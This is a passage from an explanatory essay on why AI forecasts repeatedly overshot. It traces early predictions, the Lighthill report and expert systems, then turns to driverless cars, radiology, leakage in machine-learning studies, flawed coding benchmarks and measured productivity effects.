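Good was more careful than the others and stated his uncertainty. In 1959 he guessed that the goal was 20 years away, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from there to a baby, or even a baby Newton, would mostly be a matter of expense. By 1970 his best guess was 1994, which put the goal 24 years away, compared with 20 in 1959.

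In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. This was the most extreme forecast of the period, but its attribution is the least reliable, because Minsky denied having said it and the article contained plain errors. The article was about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The journalist misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. However, nobody disputes what Minsky wrote in 1967, which was also optimistic.

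Many of their colleagues were less hopeful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had written in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

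John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, debated the optimists in 1961. Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704, a large computer of the time, could read print faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. "Will I live so long?" Pierce asked. He lived until 2002 and saw computers read both, though these machines were far more powerful than the 704.

### The perceptron

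In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network he had developed with US Navy funding. After about fifty attempts, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

At its simplest, a perceptron is a single artificial neuron with a threshold. Whenever its output is wrong, the training procedure raises or lowers the weights of the inputs that were active. This procedure always finds suitable weights if they exist, but none exist for many tasks, such as detecting when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that larger perceptrons, in which the neuron receives input from detectors that each cover part of a picture, have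 similar limits. For example, such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even only if at least one detector covers the whole picture.

Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could overcome these limits, but they had no good way to train them. When a two-layer network gives a wrong answer, it is unclear which neuron caused the error. A neuron with a threshold outputs either 0 or 1, so a small change to one weight usually doesn't affect the output, and there is no way to tell whether the change was an improvement. Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve solved this problem, because one can then calculate how much each weight contributed to the error and adjust all of them slightly. This method, called backpropagation, became widely known in 1986.

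Minsky and Papert were right about the machines they analysed, but many people drew a broader conclusion. Funding for neural networks fell to almost nothing, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes. Their book was probably not the only reason, since symbolic programs also looked more promising at the time. Current AI systems are networks that learn from a random start. In Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh describes a leading 1983 textbook that had only two sentences on such networks, in which its author wrote that none had met with any success.

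### Machine translation

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian into English. The researchers had chosen the 49 sentences themselves, and the program knew only 250 words, but the press treated the demonstration as a breakthrough. American agencies, which wanted to read Soviet scientific papers, spent about $20 million on machine translation over the following decade.

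The main obstacle to machine translation was that most common words have several meanings, and grammar often doesn't determine which one is right. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked in the field, gave the example "The box was in the pen," from a story about a child who finds his lost toy box. Readers understand that the pen is a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a program all the knowledge of this kind that people have. Trying every combination of meanings doesn't solve the problem. If ten words in a sentence have three meanings each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and the program still has no way to identify the one that makes sense.

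In 1964 the US government set up a committee called ALPAC, chaired by Pierce, to assess machine translation. It reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It also found that nobody had yet produced a usable machine translation of general scientific text, and that "none is in immediate prospect". American funding then dried up.

The committee was right about its own decade, since good general translation took several more decades and very different methods. But it did not call machine translation impossible, and it recommended basic research on language and better tools for human translators. In a popular story from the period, which seems to be untrue, a computer translates "the spirit is willing but the flesh is weak" into Russian and back and gets "the vodka is good but the meat is rotten".

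### The combinatorial explosion

Many early AI programs solved problems by searching for a sequence of actions that led to a goal. The General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon developed from 1957, compared the present situation with the goal and searched for an action that would reduce the difference. If something prevented that action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. When a parent needs to get a child to school, for example, the difference is distance, and driving reduces it. If the car has a flat battery, charging it becomes the new goal. The program could solve simple puzzles, but someone first had to specify which actions were possible and which differences they reduced.

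The number of possible plans also grows very quickly:

number of plans = *b*ᵈ

where *b* is the number of actions available at each step and *d* is the number of steps. With ten actions to choose from, there are a million plans of six steps and a trillion of twelve. A computer that is a thousand times as fast can examine plans only three steps longer. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion. They tried to limit it with heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which possibilities to examine, but a heuristic that works for chess is no use for planning a journey.

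At MIT, Minsky's students avoided the problem by working on "microworlds", which were so simple that there was little to search. The best-known result was SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote for his thesis in 1971. It simulated a robot arm above a table covered with coloured blocks. The user could type commands and questions in ordinary English, and SHRDLU would move the blocks, ask about ambiguous requests and explain what it had done.

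Many people hoped to extend SHRDLU to larger worlds, but the number of possible arrangements grows quickly even for blocks on a table. If one counts only which block stands on which, there are 13 ways to arrange three blocks, about 59 million for ten, and about 66 trillion for fifteen. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous conversation, and that the program had never worked reliably even in its own small world.

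### The Lighthill report

In 1971 the head of Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review AI as an outsider. Lighthill finished his survey in 1972 after 39 days of work, and the council published it with comments by other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*).

Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between them, mainly attempts to build general-purpose robots. He found respectable progress in automation and brain modelling but thought the bridge had failed, mainly because of the combinatorial explosion. Programs had succeeded only where their designers had put in a lot of human knowledge about a narrow subject, as with Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. The best chess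 programs, after some 25 years of work, played like experienced amateurs. He thought a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

Lighthill mentioned letters from "able and respected scientists" who still thought that all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it more realistic to expect no highly general learning systems before the end of the century, and he was right.

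Lighthill was less reliable about particular tasks. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". By the end of the 1990s, banks were using a neural network designed by LeCun and his colleagues to read handwritten cheques, and people could dictate letters to a home computer. Lighthill was describing the state of the art in 1972 rather than making a forecast, but his examples show that a task can look hopeless 25 years before machines can do it.

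The survey was less independent than it seemed. Haigh writes that its purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, Britain's most important AI centre. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, makes the more limited claim that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. He adds that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, which would explain his dislike of the bridge category. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also mentions the steer, but points out that Lighthill's conclusions were clear however much it influenced him. His possible motives don't show that his criticisms were wrong.

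John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop and founded Stanford's AI laboratory, answered the criticism in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He objected that Lighthill had overlooked the field's main purpose, which was to study how problems can be solved, whether by brains or machines. He also wrote, correctly, that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, but this makes their forecasts harder to excuse.

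McCarthy wrote that every now and then someone in his field invented a scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once the machine had the relevant knowledge. The inventors of the General Problem Solver and one later scheme had even published dates by which computers would reach certain levels of performance. They might have met those dates if their schemes had been as general as they believed. McCarthy could be too optimistic himself. He lost a £250 bet that a computer would beat the chess master David Levy by 1978.

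### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

Many accounts describe the years from about 1974 to 1980 as the first AI winter. The British government ended its support for AI at all but two universities, and Congress stopped the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), from paying for research that had no direct military purpose. ARPA had been the main sponsor of AI at MIT and Stanford.

Other historians see growth instead. Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher, called the decade from 1975 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. Haigh found that membership of SIGART, the main American society for AI at the time, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership of its parent organisation, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

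Haigh's figures measure interest rather than funding, since anyone could join SIGART without a research grant, so they are compatible with deep cuts at a few famous laboratories. People from those laboratories wrote most of the memoirs, which may be why the cuts are remembered as affecting the whole field. Haigh suggests something similar.

Researchers became more cautious. Muehlhauser examined a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI and found only three from 1971 to 1992.

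### Expert systems

By the late 1970s many researchers had concluded that a program needs knowledge more than it needs a powerful general method of reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had helped create Dendral, promoted "expert systems" based on this idea. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert and wrote down what the expert knew as rules of the form "if this is true, do that". The program then applied the rules to new cases.

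The most famous commercial example was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It checked customers' computer orders and worked out which parts each order needed. A rule might be that an order with a disk drive but no suitable controller needs a controller. The first version had 480 rules. According to Haigh, DEC's own figure of $40 million in annual savings covered R1 and a related system together, though writers often credit it all to R1. The chemical company DuPont had about 100 expert systems in use, which saved it an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 per system.

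*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) reports that investment in expert systems reached about $1 billion in 1985 alone. Most of this money went into narrow products like R1. Muehlhauser found little sign that people expected human-level AI to follow soon. For example, a 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were close to a breakthrough, but mostly described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work.

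Customers soon discovered that the systems were "brittle", meaning that they became unreliable in cases their rules did not cover and did not detect when this had happened. For example, a program for heating engineers might have the rule "if the pump is running and the radiators are cold, replace the valve". If a customer reports cold radiators while the pump is running, the program recommends a new valve, even if the radiators are cold because a decorator has taken them off the wall. Any engineer would notice this at once, but nobody thought to write a rule about it. Adding one would fix this case but not others that nobody had foreseen.

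The rules also needed constant maintenance, because products and procedures changed and the programs could not learn. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. If each cost the company $150,000 a year, the total was about $9 million, so R1 was probably still worth it. But few firms had a problem that was as expensive and as easy to express in rules, and a system that saved $100,000 a year would not have covered the cost of one specialist.

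Senator adds that expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's work. A program that diagnoses diseases saves a doctor little time, because doctors spend most of their day on other things. The market for special computers built to run AI programs began to collapse in 1987, because ordinary workstations had become almost as good and cost much less.

The techniques themselves survived. Database software came to include rules of the same kind, and programmers stopped calling them AI.

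### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1981 Japan's government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason. Its engineers designed machines with many processors to draw logical conclusions at high speed. But fast reasoning could not make up for knowledge that nobody had managed to put into the machines. Ordinary computers also improved so quickly that the special ones lost much of their advantage. The project ended in 1992 without meeting its main goals.

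It still had a large effect abroad. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which included plans for a self-driving military vehicle. According to Haigh, the planners assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would work on a large scale once computers were faster. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987, though some of the research helped later projects on self-driving cars. Speech recognition progressed well. DARPA also said that a planning program used to organise transport in the 1991 Gulf War had repaid everything the agency had ever spent on AI.

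Doug Lenat's Cyc project, funded by a consortium of American companies, was an attempt to cure brittleness by writing down common sense. Lenat estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, and that the system could then learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but Haigh reports that the grand vision has not materialised, partly because such a large body of knowledge proved impossible to keep consistent.

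In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale (not the designer of R1) warned a conference that excessive expectations might "eventually result in disaster". In his worst case, the self-driving vehicles would fail, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, the start-up companies would go bankrupt, and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. He said some people called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He considered it unlikely, but most of it happened within a decade. Nobody seriously disputes that this winter happened, and Haigh thinks the slump lasted about twenty years.

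### Explanations for the failures

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the field's methods in a 1965 paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that people don't think by working through explicit rules. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising before calculating any moves, and a listener usually picks the right meaning of a word without considering the others. A program without this sense of what is relevant has to examine every possibility, so it runs into the combinatorial explosion.

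Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents, but after reading the paper he found its criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also noted that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a digital computer when he meant it was impossible with the symbolic methods of the time. These claims are very different because neural networks also run on digital computers.

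Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for a mistake in researchers' forecasts. They treated a program that could do a task a little as the first step on a continuous path to doing it well. SHRDLU is a good example, because it relied on features of its blocks world that were absent elsewhere. But an early success is sometimes a real first step. Chess programs went from amateur level to beating the world champion largely by searching more positions on faster computers. Even McCarthy had thought that programs would probably need to recognise general patterns to play at master level. The mistake is to assume that a method will scale up without checking how the resources it needs grow with the size of the problem.

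In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Drew McDermott complained that researchers misled themselves with the names they gave parts of their programs. If a programmer calls a procedure UNDERSTAND, readers tend to believe that it understands something, but the computer would do exactly the same thing if the procedure were called G0034. McDermott recommended using meaningless names and then trying to convince people that the program deserved a name like UNDERSTAND. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement about a program that solved puzzles.

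Hans Moravec, who built robots at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, observed that researchers had misjudged which tasks were hard. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described what is now called Moravec's paradox: it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought this was because seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them effortlessly and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people find it hard even when it takes little computation. This account fits the robots of the 1970s, as Lighthill reported that researchers had found it extremely difficult to coordinate a robot's eye and hand even as well as an octopus can learn to.

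Evolutionary age can't be the whole explanation, though, because language is much younger than vision but was just as hard for computers. A few exact rules define the whole task in chess and algebra, while translating a text or controlling a robot may require knowledge of almost anything about the world.

Moravec also thought that researchers had far too little computing power. He estimated from the work done by the retina's nerve cells that a computer would need about 10 trillion calculations per second to match a whole brain. A typical research computer of the 1970s performed about a million, one ten-millionth of that. In 1961 Minsky had thought it possible, though unlikely, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. If Moravec's estimate was even roughly right, no program could have fulfilled the founders' forecasts on the computers they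 had.

His own forecasts had the opposite weakness. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach the power of a human brain before 2010. In 2003 Virginia Tech built one that performed about 10 trillion calculations per second, for roughly half that price, but nobody knew how to program it to think like a person.

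## Why machine learning fell short of expectations after 2012

From 2012 it began to look as if computers could learn to do things that nobody knew how to program. That year Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto trained a neural network to name the objects in photographs for the ImageNet competition. Its five best guesses did not include the right answer for 15% of the test photographs, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. The method, called deep learning because the networks have many layers, soon worked for speech and translation too. Companies and researchers then promised that it would drive cars, diagnose patients and take over office work. Many of the results came late or were smaller than promised, for reasons that differ from case to case.

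### Driverless cars and compounding errors

A demonstration that works 99% of the time looks impressive, but a long task gives a system many chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the task, then

chance of completing *n* steps = *p*ⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps is 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000.

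If a system can correct its own mistakes, the formula underestimates how reliable it is. A system that detects and fixes nine out of ten mistakes in effect raises its accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step. For example, a program that writes code can run it and try again, whereas a self-driving car that makes a mistake at a junction may not get a second attempt.

The promises about driverless cars mostly came after impressive demonstrations.

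| Who | Year | Promise or aim | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars | 2017 | Google's project, now called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Chris Urmson, Google | 2015 | His 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence | about 2020 | People still need one |
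| Ford | 2016 | Large numbers of taxis without steering wheels | 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars | 2021 | People still drove nearly all of them |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

One reason for the delays is that cars keep encountering unusual situations on the road. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, who should have braked, was looking at a phone.

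It also takes a very long time to prove that a car is safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked this out in 2016. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, a company must drive *n* miles without a death, where

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

This gives *n* = 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far, and any large change to the software would arguably mean starting again from zero miles.

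Waymo now runs a large robotaxi service. It operated in 14 cities in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October the company announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo's own researchers found in 2025 that, across 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The cars had not driven enough miles to compare deaths.

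This is a small part of what people expected, though. California has about 39 million residents, so even if each made only one car trip a day, fewer than one trip in 700 would be with Waymo. Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, which adds to the cost of every ride. The cars also keep to areas the company has mapped in detail, and they can request advice from remote staff. Brin's promise came true about three years late, but nobody sells a car that can drive itself anywhere a person can.

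Early promises also mislead people outside the industry. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter by the AAAI's panel, mentions social scientists who studied new occupations for truck drivers because they believed forecasts about self-driving trucks, which did not arrive when predicted.

### Radiologists and the rest of the job

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although he added, "It might be 10 years".

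Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Of the 7,469 vacancies advertised in May 2026, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55%.

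The economist Gans, who heard the remark in person, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training people for the job. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work, what patients need and who pays, which he had not studied.

Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Suppose they spend 40% of their time reading scans, and AI halves the reading time. They then need only 80% as much time per patient, so each can handle 25% more patients. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made imaging faster and cheaper. In this example, that growth in demand would have absorbed the entire gain. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid also protect the job by paying for a scan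 only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. A Swedish breast screening trial with more than 100,000 women provides good evidence for this revised forecast. Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and reduced scan-reading work by 44%, with at least one radiologist still looking at each scan.

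Employment figures don't measure how well AI reads scans, because hospitals would need a doctor's signature even if the software were perfect. They do show that progress on a job's best-known task is not enough to conclude that the job will disappear. An AGI, however, could by definition do the other cognitive parts of the job too. Christoph Herpfer, an economist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs were probably safe in the medium term, but he made an exception for AGI.

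The forecast itself may have done some harm. The trainee radiologist who wrote The New Republic's article knew people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

### Covid-19 scans and leaked answers

In early 2020 many hospitals could not get enough laboratory tests for Covid-19, so research groups around the world trained networks to detect it from chest scans. In February the Chinese company Alibaba said its system could do so in 20 seconds with 96% accuracy. Many academic papers soon reported similar or better figures.

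Michael Roberts and colleagues at Cambridge reviewed this research in 2021. They found 2,212 studies, selected the 62 that were documented well enough to assess, and concluded that none of the models was fit for use with patients.

A common fault was a poor choice of comparison scans. Several groups took their Covid-19 scans from adults but their other scans from a collection of children aged one to five. If a network trains on 1,000 scans of each kind, the rule "large ribcage means Covid-19" gets every case right, including new cases from the same two sources. In a ward with 100 adults, of whom 20 have the disease, the same rule diagnoses Covid-19 in all 100 and is wrong for 80 of them.

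Researchers at the University of Washington found subtler examples. Their networks had learned to use features such as the letters that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray, which differed between the hospitals that supplied the data. The networks did much worse on scans from other hospitals. The reported accuracy did not reflect the effect of this distribution shift, because the researchers had tested the networks on data that contained the same shortcuts.

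Better models for diagnosing Covid-19 from scans might have followed, but hospitals no longer needed them once laboratory tests became plentiful. The promise of such diagnosis therefore went unfulfilled, although other AI tools for radiology have since come into everyday use.

A related fault is leakage, which occurs when information about the test answers gets into the training data or the inputs. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. In 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields and counted 294 affected papers.

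Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that machine learning was far better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. In one paper, the researchers had filled gaps in their data with estimates based on all the cases, including those they later used to test their models. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors, the complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

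Leakage nearly always makes a model look better than it is, and researchers have little reason to suspect an error when the result is what they hoped for. They are more likely to look for a bug when a model scores 55% than when it scores 99%, so they may publish the inflated score. Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 294 papers doesn't show how common leakage is overall, because it covers a tiny fraction of all research that uses machine learning and they looked for fields where others had already found problems.

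### What a coding benchmark measured

This problem is worse for language models because they train on much of the public internet, which includes many tests and their answers. SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used test of AI programming, consists of 500 real faults from public software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and writes a fix. Hidden automatic tests then check whether the fix works. The best score had reached 80.9% by early 2026, which could be misread as showing that AI could do four fifths of a programmer's work.

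OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. These flaws mostly make the benchmark understate what AI can do. For example, one test rejected correct fixes unless they contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description. Critics nevertheless cite the 59.4% figure as evidence that the benchmark overstates AI's abilities.

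The 82 flawed problems made up about 16% of the 500. If none of them could be solved honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid, so experts disagree about what counts as a flaw.

The audit also found leaked answers, which inflate scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a detail missing from the description, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from a later version's release notes. The two kinds of error push the score in opposite directions, and the audit does not establish which is larger.

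OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited that benchmark too, and its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks, because the working ones make up only about 70% of the benchmark. One likely reason is that some tests accept incomplete fixes.

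Even a fix that deserves to pass the tests may not be good enough to use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 fixes written by AI, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed fixes by people that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed. The rejected fixes were badly written, broke other parts of the program, or did not solve the problem.

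This is the best evidence that the benchmark overstated how useful the models were. But METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on the models' ability. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may write better fixes.

### Faster programmers, few extra products

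Judging by the benchmarks, AI should have made programmers much faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers chose at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI.

The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. A task that takes two hours without AI would have taken them about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took 1 hour 36. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings.

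The trial is strong evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but weaker evidence about AI's effect on programming in general. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code and strict standards. A newcomer to a small project might have gained much more. The tools date from early 2025, and fewer than half of the developers had used the main one before.

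In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't prove that AI helped.

METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% of the participants held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. The study therefore lost the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse. The original result was probably out of date within a year, but nobody has an equally good measurement to replace it.

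*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

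| Measure | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor substitute for more human effort. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, is

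output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but even an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%. This is a less rigid version of Amdahl's law.

The comparison is not a randomised trial. People may adopt a tool just when they start a big project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks, and found no such jump when they applied the same method to tools without AI. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

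They then looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, draws a more optimistic conclusion from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code as before. If each line is as good and as concise as it used to be, he argues, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. His assumption about quality matters a lot, since code on GitHub increased 17-fold while releases rose only 30%. However, a laboratory that uses code to run experiments may have fewer bottlenecks than a company that must release a product.

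Survey responses from companies show a similar gap. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025, although more organisations were using AI on a large scale. In the 2025 survey, 32% had expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, and about half that share reported in 2026 that it had.

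The 80% may be too high, since the developers in the 2025 trial wrongly believed AI had helped them. But profit is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs with AI, competition may force prices down, so customers benefit and profits stay the same.

A slow start is normal for a technology that requires firms to reorganise. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent years changing how they worked. AI may follow the same course, though by late 2026 most evidence of large gains came from individual tasks. Today's systems do only part of the work, which creates bottlenecks. A system that could also review code, test it and decide what users need would remove many of them.

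### Who gains from bold claims

A start-up that promises driverless taxis next year will raise money more easily than one that promises them in fifteen years. This can bias public promises even if nobody lies. Suppose ten companies honestly estimate that the technology will take between 5 and 15 years, and it actually takes 10. If investors choose the company that estimated 5, the public will hear mostly from the most overoptimistic company.

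The same selection can distort test results. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues, whom Landgrebe and Smith cite, found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If chance varies each version's score with a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score among 20 equally good versions will on average be about 19 points too high.

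Expectations had grown high by the time OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman, its head, posted a picture of the Death Star from *Star Wars* the evening before, and at the launch compared using the model to talking to an expert with a doctorate. A chart of SWE-bench Verified scores in the presentation showed a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%. Many users were disappointed, and Gary Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Some users missed its predecessor GPT-4o so much that OpenAI quickly brought it back for paying customers. Altman said a fault in the system that chose between models had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" on the first day.

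GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4, which was over two years old, but only moderately better than o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. People who expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had already seen much of it arrive in smaller steps. Some commentators wrongly concluded that progress was stalling; thirteen months later, GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath showed that it was not. A bad reception is evidence that a company promised too much, but it is weak evidence of how fast the technology is improving.

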